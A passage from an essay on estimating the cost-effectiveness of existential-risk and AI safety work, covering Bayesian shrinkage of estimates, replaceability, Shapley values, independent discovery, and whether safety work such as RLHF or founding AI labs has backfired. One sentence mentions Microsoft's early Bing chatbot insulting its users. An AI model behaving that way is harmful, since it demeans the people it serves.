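Organizations could similarly say how much money they would accept to lose a recent hire. Their answers would show how scarce good candidates are and how much managers value them. But, as with Muehlhauser's defence of his own pay, the answers could be accurate even if the organization has no effect on existential risk. Such comparisons of hires or grants measure beliefs about relative value. If the people questioned have read the same essays and talk to each other, they may agree and all be wrong.

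### Why high estimates should shrink

Suppose 100 projects are equally good, and someone estimates the value of each with a typical error of a factor of ten in either direction. The project with the highest estimate will look about 300 times as good as it is. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Even if the estimates are unbiased on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated.

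Holden Karnofsky made a closely related argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that an estimate should be combined with a prior, which is what one would expect of a project before seeing its estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that he didn't directly mention the optimizer's curse.

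He illustrated this with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. It treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of five, so a few enthusiastic drinkers can't put an unknown beer at the top. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while a beer with 100 of them scores 4.88.

Karnofsky applied a formula worked out by Dario Amodei to charities. It assumes that both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, and it averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Because projects may differ by large factors, it makes sense to apply the formula to powers of ten, so that a typical project is at 0 and one that is 1,000 times as good is at 3.

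Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true differences and *e* that of the errors. With *s* = 0.5, about two thirds of projects are within a factor of three of the typical one. With *e* = 1, about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. A claimed thousandfold advantage becomes

$$3 \times \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} = 3 \times \frac{0.25}{0.25+1} = 0.6$$

and 10 to the power of 0.6 is about 4. The project is probably better than a typical one, but by a factor of about four instead of 1,000.

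Both inputs are open to dispute. With *s* = 0.5, the best 2.5% of projects would be about eight times as good as the mean, which is within the range of three to ten that 80,000 Hours guessed for measurable projects. An error of a factor of ten also seems reasonable, and perhaps low, because the estimate for bednets was off by about that much despite all the trials. Two of the earlier estimates of the cost of averting a microdoom through AI safety, $1,000 and $100 million, differ by a factor of 100,000. The next table gives the adjusted size of a thousandfold claim for other values.

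| Spread of true differences (*s*) | Error 0.5 | Error 1 | Error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 250 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 670 times | 250 times | 32 times |

In a comment on the GiveWell post, David Barry tried to infer what the two sides of a dispute about health charities believed. He thought GiveWell expected the middle 95% of charities to span four powers of ten, which makes *s* about 1. He thought Giving What We Can, which promotes donations to effective charities and took high estimates more seriously, expected them to span only one, which makes *s* about 0.25. If he was right, GiveWell was the more sceptical side even though its prior discounts extreme estimates less. With an error of 1, an estimated thousandfold advantage would shrink to 32-fold under GiveWell's prior and to 1.5-fold under Giving What We Can's.

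Karnofsky also objected to the common practice of dividing a high estimate by some round number to be cautious. Dividing 1,000 by ten feels conservative but leaves a hundredfold advantage, 25 times the formula's result with *s* = 0.5 and *e* = 1. The right reduction depends on how unreliable the estimate is, and for a wild guess it can be enormous.

His most striking result was about Pascal's mugging, for which he used ordinary units instead of powers of ten and assumed that the error is as large as the claim itself. A claim of size *X* is then worth *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claim of ten is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001. A victim should therefore pay less when the mugger promises more. This depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error is a fixed number of powers of ten, a larger claim is discounted more but is still worth more than a smaller one.

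Karnofsky used the formula to defend a preference for claims that several unrelated arguments support. He did not want donors to calculate with it, because they rarely know the prior or the error. Four independent estimates with an error of 1 each are together as accurate as one with an error of 0.5. If all four gave 1,000, the formula would reduce that to about 32, compared with four for a single estimate. Estimates that draw on each other, as Kwa's prices drew on Zhang's, provide less evidence than independent ones.

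### The case for a heavier-tailed prior

Kaas (2013) replied to Karnofsky in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. Kaas accepted that estimates should shrink, but argued that they shrink enough to make existential risk charities a bad choice only if the prior nearly rules out high values. MIRI, the institute that had looked so good in Salamon's estimate, funded the work, and Karnofsky was among the people who gave feedback on a draft.

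In one of Karnofsky's examples, the prior is a bell curve and the estimate is ten standard deviations above its centre. Under that prior, a value that high is about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so anyone who received such an estimate should suspect the prior was wrong. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, a difference that would have been nearly impossible under a bell-curve prior.

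Using powers of ten makes the prior less extreme, but Kaas pointed out that it also changes the expected value. In the example where the estimate shrank from 1,000 to four, four is the middle of the range of plausible values. The average is about seven, because the few cases in which the project is extremely good raise it.

A power law is a prior with a heavier tail, in which each tenfold increase in value makes projects rarer by the same factor. Kaas used one in which projects that are at least ten times as good are about a thirtieth as common. An even heavier version makes them a tenth as common. With the same error of one power of ten, the expected advantages over a typical project are:

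| Prior | Claim of 1,000 times | Claim of 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve in powers of ten, *s* = 0.5 | 7 times | 27 times |
| Power law, ten times better is a thirtieth as common | 12 times | 5,000 times |
| Power law, ten times better is a tenth as common | 84 times | 70,000 times |

The bell curve removes a fixed proportion of the exponent, so it cuts larger claims by a larger factor. A power law divides all large claims by about the same number, roughly 200 in the second version and 14 in the third. The choice of prior therefore matters moderately for a claim of 1,000 and far more for a claim of a million.

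Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of an effect at least as large as *X* falls faster than *X* rises. In the last row the probability falls exactly as fast, so the prior alone makes the expected value of a randomly chosen project infinite. He saw results like this as a reason to reject such priors. Kaas replied that a probability has to come from a model of the world, not from a wish to avoid awkward conclusions. That seems right, but it applies equally to anyone who picks a heavy-tailed prior because it favours their cause.

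For this reason Kaas also defended the less extreme power law, under which a random charity has only a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the level claimed for existential risk work. But nobody would expect most of those million charities to have huge effects, and strong evidence can justify believing something that was very unlikely beforehand. A traveller who meets a friend in a foreign country soon becomes certain of who it is, although the odds against meeting that particular person were perhaps billions to one.

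The comparison to recognizing a face is less helpful than it looks. Seeing a familiar face is strong evidence of who someone is, because strangers almost never look that similar. A calculation that shows a project saving huge numbers of lives is weak evidence that the project is good, because people can produce one almost as easily for a worthless project. The dispute is therefore partly about the quality of the estimates, and a better prior can't settle that part.

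Kaas also considered an all-or-nothing case, in which Salamon's estimate is either right or worthless. The estimate made AI safety about 10,000 times as cost-effective as international aid at saving people now alive, so aid is the better choice only if the chance that the estimate is right is below one in 10,000. This ignores the possibility that the estimate is partly right, but it explains why many supporters found Karnofsky's argument unconvincing. They could accept a 99% chance that the estimate was worthless and still consider AI safety about 100 times as cost-effective as aid. Karnofsky had anticipated this reasoning and replied that 99% may be far too low a chance of error for an estimate with almost no support.

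Kaas's warning against counting the same doubt twice applies to both sides. This happens when the person who made an estimate has already lowered it because it looked too good to be true, and a reader then lowers it again for the same reason. People who make estimates should explain how they have already adjusted them for scepticism, but few do.

### How side effects narrow the differences

The writer Brian Tomasik has argued that charities differ less than they seem to, because their side effects overlap and many charities influence the future through the same causes. For example, saving a child's life also affects a country's economy, its politics and the number of people who might later work on other problems. Suppose one project directly achieves 1,000 units of good and another achieves one. If the second also produces 1% of the first project's benefit as a side effect, its total is 11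 units, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 90.

In a comment on Kaas's essay, Nick Beckstead similarly suggested that Karnofsky's position is more plausible if the prior covers all the good that follows from saving a life, including any reduction in existential risk. On that measure, an ordinary charity also has some chance of an enormous effect, so one can accept a prior with a modest spread without denying that the future could be vast.

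The best answer is that 1% may be far too high. Kaas tried to calculate one side effect of aid, assuming that saving lives speeds up economic growth and so brings forward the settlement of space. If a country of 100 million people changes the date by one month, each person changes it by about a billionth of a year. According to a model that Kaas cites, a whole year's delay loses only about as much as a one-in-several-billion chance of extinction. Through this route, saving a life for $1,000 would be worth about as much as reducing extinction risk by one in billions of billions. At that rate, a donor would have to spend far more than the world's annual income to match one microdoom.

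That calculation covers only the speed of growth. Growth could also change the risk, either by making societies more stable or by bringing dangerous technology sooner, and Kaas had no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if distributing bednets were also one of the best ways to prevent extinction. A project designed to prevent extinction should normally do better, unless people understand so little about what makes the world safer that their designs are no better than chance.

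Tomasik's argument is stronger when both projects address existential risk. Two AI safety groups may train researchers who later move between them, publish results that both use, and try to persuade the same officials. If the weaker group indirectly produces even a tenth of the stronger group's benefit, the stronger group can't be more than ten times as valuable. But side effects can also be harmful, which may make the gap between two projects wider than their direct effects suggest.

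## What would have happened anyway, and who gets the credit

Even an outstanding researcher adds little if someone equally good would otherwise have done the same work. The factor *C* accounts for this. It is the chance that the same improvement would not have happened anyway. Hazem assumed that nobody else would have done 30% of his research. If he had assumed 3%, his answer would have been a tenth as large.

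### Replaceability

When 80,000 Hours started in 2012, one of its main ideas was that a person's impact depends on what would have happened without them. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have performed many of them, so her taking the job probably saved fewer than 100 lives. The more easily an employer can find someone equally good, the more replaceable she is and the less difference she makes.

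In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that the direct effect of taking a job is typically near zero. It used this to argue for earning a high salary and donating much of it, because few people give away 30% of their income and the next person in the job probably wouldn't. It also partly defended jobs that might be harmful, on the grounds that someone else would do the harm anyway. People still defend jobs at AI companies this way.

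Benjamin Todd withdrew much of this in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He gave three reasons why a person's real effect may be close to what it seems:

- The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary.
- The best candidate is often much better than the next best.
- The person who would have taken the job can now do something useful elsewhere.

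Todd still thought the argument was sound, but it shows only that the real effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. Half of a large benefit or harm is still large. He added that, on most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. He apologized because the simple version of the argument may have discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including some at 80,000 Hours.

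An invented example shows how much his reasons can matter. Suppose a researcher would do work worth 100 in a certain job. There is a 70% chance that the employer would otherwise hire a runner-up, whose work there would be worth 80. If the runner-up doesn't get the job, they do work worth 30 elsewhere. By taking the job, the researcher adds

$$100 - 0.7 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 30 = 65$$

Ignoring replaceability would give 100, and simply subtracting the runner-up's work would give 20. The researcher then has to compare the 65 with what they would have done instead.

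The last term may be worth less than it seems. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that the runner-up will pursue their own priorities, which may differ greatly from the researcher's. If the researcher thinks the runner-up's other work is only a tenth as valuable, the total falls to about 46.

The employer can best estimate the 70% and the 80. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* suggests asking the hiring manager and applying for jobs with less competition. A manager who wants to hire someone has a reason to tell them they would be hard to replace, so the manager's answer is useful but not impartial.

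### Counting a result twice, or not at all

Counterfactual impact gives strange totals when several people contribute to the same result. Sempere (2019), the forecaster who later collected prices for a basis point as NunoSempere, gives an example in *Shapley values*. Two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10 units.

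If two donors fund a joint project that needs them both, each can truthfully claim its full impact of 15. The claims add up to 30, twice the good the project does. If they fund separate projects, each can claim only 10, but the world gains 20. Donors who want the largest claim will therefore prefer the joint project, which does less good.

The same double counting can happen with matched donations. If the backers of the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal would have kept their matching $100 if a reader had not given $100, the reader and the backers can each claim to have brought in $200, but the institute received only $200 in total.

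When either person alone would have been enough, the claims give too little credit instead. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so if one of them hadn't, the world would still have had it from the other. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere also gives an example involving harm, in which ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model and the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway.

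The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both problems. To calculate a person's share, imagine the participants joining in every possible order, note how much the total rises when that person joins, and take the average:

$$\text{share of person } i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{all orders}} \big[\text{value once } i \text{ joins} - \text{value just before}\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of participants and *n*! is the number of possible orders. For two people and a result worth 1, there are two orders:

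| | Both needed: Alice | Both needed: Bob | Either is enough: Alice | Either is enough: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice joins first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob joins first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Counterfactual impact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sempere recommends Shapley values because they always add up to the total value produced, give equal shares to people who contribute equally, and don't reward a donor for waiting until others have paid. He also argues that people who maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. Suppose 20 people can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. Each has a counterfactual impact of 100 in the joint project, but a Shapley value of 5. If they maximize their Shapley values, they will work alone and produce 200 in total instead of 100.

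Shapley values also change how credit for a job is divided. Suppose an organization creates a position in which someone can do 100 units of good, and seven equally suitable applicants would otherwise be idle. The organization's counterfactual impact is 100 and each applicant's is zero. The organization's Shapley value is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the values for six applicants.)

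### Credit and decisions

The main objection to Shapley values is that people making a decision need to know what it will change, and they can't learn that from their share of the credit. Suppose a donor can give $5,000 to one of two projects. The first would save three lives but has a 99.9% chance of getting the money from someone else. The second would save one life, and nobody else will fund it. A simple Shapley calculation credits the donor with 1.5 lives for the first and one for the second. But donating to the first saves only 0.003 lives in expectation, so the donor should choose the second. Derek Parfit had made the same kind of objection to the idea that each participant should count a share of the total.

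Defenders of Shapley values reply that this objection misapplies them. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project, and Alice's money will do 15 units of good there or ten elsewhere. Splitting the credit equally would give her only 7.5 units for the joint project and lead her to the worse choice. But defenders argue that Bob's payment is now a fixed part of her situation, so Alice is the only participant. Her Shapley value is then the same as her counterfactual impact, which is the number the critics wanted to use.

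It's harder to estimate what would have happened anyway when others haven't decided yet and will react. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that donors who are careless about counterfactuals can overestimate or underestimate their contribution and make worse decisions. A large funder that always waits for others to pay first may teach them to wait too, but a careful counterfactual estimate would include that reaction. Alice and Bob don't need Shapley values either. If they talk, they can see that 20 is more than 15. If they don't, counterfactual reasoning leads Alice to choose the joint project only if she expects Bob to choose it too, since it can't go ahead without him.

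The logarithmic model of AI safety careers illustrates the difference. If the 350 people already in the field are interchangeable, each one's Shapley value equals their average of about 290 microdooms averted. A historian could reasonably use that figure to divide the credit, but the next person to join averts only 49.

Shapley values also depend on who counts as a separate participant. In one of Sempere's examples, a government spends $60 million to vaccinate three million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that persuade another half a million to come. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each, although it sends the same reminders to the same people.

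If saving a life requires a charity, an evaluator, a publicist and a donor, and each spends $5,000, each can say that it saved a life for $5,000, even though the total cost was $20,000. The total matters when comparing the cost of whole systems. But if the evaluator's report is already finished, nobody has to pay for it again when the next donor gives, so the extra cost of saving another life may be much closer to $5,000.

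A Shapley value requires many alternative histories, and in existential risk nobody can observe even one. In 2026, NunoSempere called Shapley values "even more impossible" than randomized trials for this purpose. He suggested approximating them by reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that a result needs. That is reasonable when everyone is necessary and the estimate credits each person with the whole result. If the estimate has already divided the result among them, reducing it again would apply the same correction twice.

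### A result two years early

Achieving a result sooner can be valuable even if someone else would certainly have achieved it later. Suppose an inventor produces a water filter in 2030 that saves 100,000 lives a year for 50 years, until something better replaces it. If nobody else would have invented it, the inventor saves five million lives. If a rival would have produced the same filter in 2032, the same work only brings it forward by two years and saves 200,000 lives.

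Usually nobody knows when a rival would have succeeded. If there is a chance *h* each year that someone else produces the filter, the expected number of years gained, out of *T* years of use, is

$$\frac{1 - (1-h)^T}{h}$$

With *T* = 50, the inventor gains two years if *h* = 50% and about 29 years, or 2.9 million lives, if *h* = 2.5%.

Extinction can happen only once, so having a safeguard two years earlier may prevent it or make no difference. Suppose a method for controlling advanced AI arrives in 2032 instead of 2034. If the first system that requires it appears in 2033, the earlier date prevents the catastrophe. If that system appears in 2036, either date is early enough. When nobody knows when the system will appear, the expected value of having the method sooner lies between these two cases. If the risk is 0.5% a year and the method removes all of it, having it two years sooner averts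 about one percentage point of risk. If nobody else would have found it for 50 years, it averts about 22 percentage points.

The best evidence on *h* comes from *How common is independent discovery?*, in which Clancy looks at whole fields rather than famous coincidences. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects are beaten to their result before they finish. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected at most 0.02% of US patents.

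Clancy then supposes that a researcher drops an idea that would have taken a year to publish, and that the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2% to 3% a year. The chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If projects take two years, that chance rises to between 74% and 82%.

Clancy acknowledges that these numbers are rough. An idea may become easier to find as knowledge around it grows, and independent discovery is more common for ideas that people already know will be big. The numbers are therefore hard to apply to existential risk. A method that everyone in AI safety is looking for will probably have several discoverers. An unfashionable idea in a field of a thousand people might go undiscovered for decades, but most unfashionable ideas are also less valuable.

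### The claim that technology follows its own course

Some people think that hardly anyone's work determines whether a new technology gets developed. In October 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, argued in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate all work, and according to Fortune, its founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where people can put up barriers but only delay its arrival at the bottom.

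Much of the evidence is about inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter's account of the legal battle that followed, which cost millions of dollars and lasted until 1879. Who got the credit mattered a great deal to the companies, although the world would have had a telephone either way.

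By 1922, researchers had collected nearly 150 cases of people independently making the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that this is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Kelly (2010) reasoned that if different people tend to arrive at the same inventions, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

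Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, cities with street grids, and bureaucracies, after more than 10,000 years apart. They add that governments have failed to suppress technologies that offer a unique advantage, such as nuclear weapons and strong encryption. They accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but think it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a large advantage, so one generation of restraint is little evidence against their view.

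The list of coincidences shows that independent invention happens, but not how often, because nobody compiled a list of ideas that only one person had. Clancy's data suggest that for most ideas, nobody else was close to discovering them. During the Cold War, mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States had little contact, and each side developed results that the other didn't have. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

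Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, gives older examples in *Technocalvinism*. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Drago also credits subsidies with making renewable energy competitive with fossil fuels, and sees no reason why technologies for cyberattack must come before those for defence. A determinist can reply that the wheel and the complex machine did arrive in the end. Drago objects that a theory that allows unlimited time can never be proved wrong. This is a fair criticism of the claim that people will invent everything eventually, but less so of the narrower claim that they soon adopt anything with a large and immediate advantage.

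Drago also finds it suspicious that the Mechanize essay ends by advertising for engineers, since an inevitable event shouldn't need help. But there is no contradiction if new engineers can change the date. Barnett and colleagues want automation sooner because they expect it to produce medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, so by their own reasoning a few years can matter enormously. People who worry about AI can likewise accept that its arrival is inevitable and still think it matters whether safety methods are developed first.

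### Leaders who died in office

Countries nearly always replace a leader who dies, so the effect of the death shows how replaceable the leader was. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used this to study economic growth. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who modelled spending on AI risk.) Comparing growth under different leaders would normally be misleading because recessions and booms help decide who stays in power. Jones and Olken therefore looked at 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the state of the economy hadn't determined when these leaders died.

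For each leader's death, "Do Leaders Matter?" compares average growth over the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. It then tests whether growth changed by more than it usually does in that country. The variance of the changes was 31% larger than expected if leaders made no difference. This implies that a leader who is one standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, which would make a country about 16% richer after a decade than it would otherwise have been. The same test found nothing unusual when it was repeated with dates five or six years before the deaths.

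The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. It was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% under Samora Machel and 2.4% after his death. Either change could be a coincidence, which is why the test uses all 57 deaths. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, but their sample included only about 22 democratic leaders, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

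The result rules out the view, which they associate with Tolstoy, that leaders are mere labels for events they don't control. It doesn't refute Mechanize, because Mao could hold back China's economy without changing what people elsewhere invented. It is also weak evidence about most people who work on existential risk. An officer such as Petrov may have an autocrat's freedom of action for a few minutes, but a researcher or grantmaker is usually constrained by colleagues, competitors and a budget.

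Power also doesn't guarantee a good effect. Across the 57 deaths, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero. Replacing a leader often made a large difference, but nobody could have predicted from the death alone whether the country would do better or worse.

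## Efforts that may increase the risk

Work on existential risk could greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it. Karnofsky's method of shrinking high estimates can't account for the possible increase when it is applied to powers of ten. A power of ten is never negative, so the method can reduce an advantage but can't turn it into harm.

Consider a project that removes 10 microdooms if it goes well and adds 10 if it backfires. With a 60% chance of going well, the expected number removed is

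$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If the project has a 50% chance of reducing the risk rather than increasing it, it achieves nothing on average, and at 45% it adds one microdoom. Few people could defend an estimate of 60% against someone who believed 45%. Yet for a project with a hundred times the leverage, the project would remove 200 microdooms on average at 60% and add 100 at 45%. Counting only people alive today, that is equivalent to saving 1.6 million people or killing 800,000.

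Higher leverage also makes it more valuable to find out beforehand whether a project would reduce or increase the risk. Someone who knew this would start the smaller project only if it would reduce the risk, which raises the expected gain from 2 microdooms to 6. For the larger project, the expected gain rises from 200 to 600.

### How models allow for harm

Hazem's calculator for AI safety careers did not account for the possibility that research does harm. In a comment on his post, Michael Dickens called this its biggest omission. Dickens believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and that work on today's models may crowd out more important long-term work. Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of staff lowers the risk by some percentage and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same percentage. That would reduce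 his figure of $5.1 million a year by a fifth, to about $4.1 million.

Dickens was not sure this was the right fix. He thought people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they could explain why such work had done harm in the past and how they would avoid repeating it. That requirement seems wiser than adjusting the calculator, since the 90% would be another guess.

Rethink Priorities included harm from the start in a model that compares charitable causes. For a small AI safety project, another commenter on Hazem's post listed its default values:

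- the chance that the project has no effect: 96.4%
- the chance that an effect, if there is one, is good: 70%
- the increase in the probability of extinction if the effect is bad: 30%

Elsewhere, the commenter has treated the last number as relative to the benefit of a successful project, not to the total risk. If so, a bad outcome does 30% as much harm as a good outcome does good. The project then has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm, and the possibility of harm reduces its expected value by only about 13%. If bad outcomes were as large as good ones, the reduction would be 43%. The project would do harm on average only if bad outcomes were more than 2.3 times as large as good ones.

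Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute behind Salamon's estimate, rejects the 96.4%. In a comment of 10 April 2026, also on Hazem's post, he wrote that whatever people do with AI will obviously outweigh everything else in their lives, and that "having the sign end up positive" is the hard part. He thinks it is very difficult to have no effect, because even nonsense research does harm by distracting people, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope.

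Yudkowsky's examples show how useless work could do a little harm, but not that the harm is large. One bad paper takes some attention from a thousand readers, who may forget it within a week. His view is more convincing when applied to people with real influence, such as someone who persuades a government that a dangerous system is safe.

When Rethink Priorities' model allows a long future, the expected value of work on existential risk swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, although each run contains 150,000 simulations. It stabilizes only after billions of simulations, because the few in which a project saves or destroys an enormous future dominate the average. The model assumes that a project's chance of backfiring is unrelated to how quickly humans would settle space. If projects were more likely to backfire in scenarios with fast settlement, the average could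 be hugely negative.

The choice between projects also depends on a person's attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a risky project with a cautious one that has a smaller expected effect but is more likely to help. Someone who maximizes expected value would prefer the risky project, but someone moderately averse to achieving nothing or doing harm would rate both as worse than doing nothing. An expected value maximizer would give up saving ten people for certain to get any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. Under one of the methods tested, someone who insists on at least a 3% chance would reject every existential risk project in the comparison.

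That kind of caution is about the donor's own record. Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should still value both projects, because extinction is one of those outcomes. But if they are also wary of acting on uncertain probabilities, the risky project again becomes worse than doing nothing.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a newer model for dividing donations between funds. Users can penalize possible harm and ignore distant effects whose direction they consider arbitrary. The model assumes that each fund becomes less effective as it receives more money, but doesn't distinguish between a fund that runs out of good ideas and one that becomes more likely to backfire. That distinction matters in AI policy, where, as the *Methodology* acknowledges, one group's bad intervention can damage the prospects of others.

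### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

NunoSempere doubts that the AI safety community has done more good than harm so far. He notes that the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, so his remark is weak evidence of how much Yudkowsky mattered.

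Concerns about existing AI companies also helped lead to new ones. Elon Musk backed OpenAI in 2015 partly because he didn't trust Google, which had bought DeepMind. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to emphasize safety more. NunoSempere adds that less scrupulous people also learn from warnings about powerful AI that AI will be powerful. He thinks the success of the three companies attracted imitators such as Mistral and Inflection AI.

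Defenders can reply that large technology companies would have built these systems anyway, and that it is better to have worried people in charge of some of them. In the forum discussion *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant pointed out that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also said that Alec Radford's work on pre-training such models on large amounts of text had no connection with safety research. But Radford did that work at OpenAI, which might not have existed without people who worried about AI, so his example gives the defence less support.

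Both sides need an estimate of how much later today's systems would have arrived without these companies, and how much less safety research there would have been. Without one, a person can reasonably believe that the safety community's largest effect so far has been to speed up the technology it fears. NunoSempere considers the possibility that extra attention no longer does harm because everyone already knows that AI is important. That may be a good reason to continue the work, but it doesn't undo any earlier harm.

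### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why the funder recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. The funder said it recommended the grant because of this partnership, not because of what the money would buy. It thought that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on safety.

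A critic wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that a grant to OpenAI was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. The critic thought OpenAI gained mainly from the funder presenting it as a serious safety project. If so, the grant could have done harm even if OpenAI never needed the money, by making it easier to recruit people who cared about safety. Recruiting them could also have done good if the company would have grown without them.

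Open Philanthropy also disclosed a conflict of interest. It had judged OpenAI a leading organization based largely on its own technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties don't make the judgement wrong, and OpenAI did become as important as Open Philanthropy had predicted.

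Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. That was the right test, but a commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that it is generally difficult to establish what a board member's influence changed. The commenter also said that Altman had offered the seat as a friendly invitation and was not desperate for the money. This account weakens the claim that the grant sped OpenAI up, but also suggests that OpenAI had little need to make concessions in return.

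Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which included former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Board members had formal power over the company, but they couldn't use it against the wishes of its employees and investors.

### Training models on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Christiano and others developed the method partly as safety research, because it lets people train a system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The method also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell.

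In the forum discussion, a critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launch, and the critic thought it had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of extra investment. Someone who had worked on RLHF replied that imitating well-written conversations would have worked nearly as well. Others said people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and easy to use.

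The critic later cited Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which was notorious for insulting its users. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, the chatbot is decent evidence that RLHF made a commercial difference, although one can't tell from a single badly behaved product how well a more careful company would have done without RLHF.

The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than about the principle. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. The defender accepted this as possible and estimated that the $10 billion would bring very capable AI forward by one or two weeks. Never releasing ChatGPT might have delayed such AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money did three to five times as much harm as other AI investment because more of it went directly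 towards very capable systems. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse.

If a field of 1,100 people loses one to four weeks of preparation, it loses 21 to 85 person-years of safety work. RLHF could easily be worth more than that to safety if it also helps to control much more capable systems, but it probably isn't if it only makes today's systems polite. This comparison leaves out RLHF's possible effect on competition, which could be far larger than the effect of a few weeks' delay.

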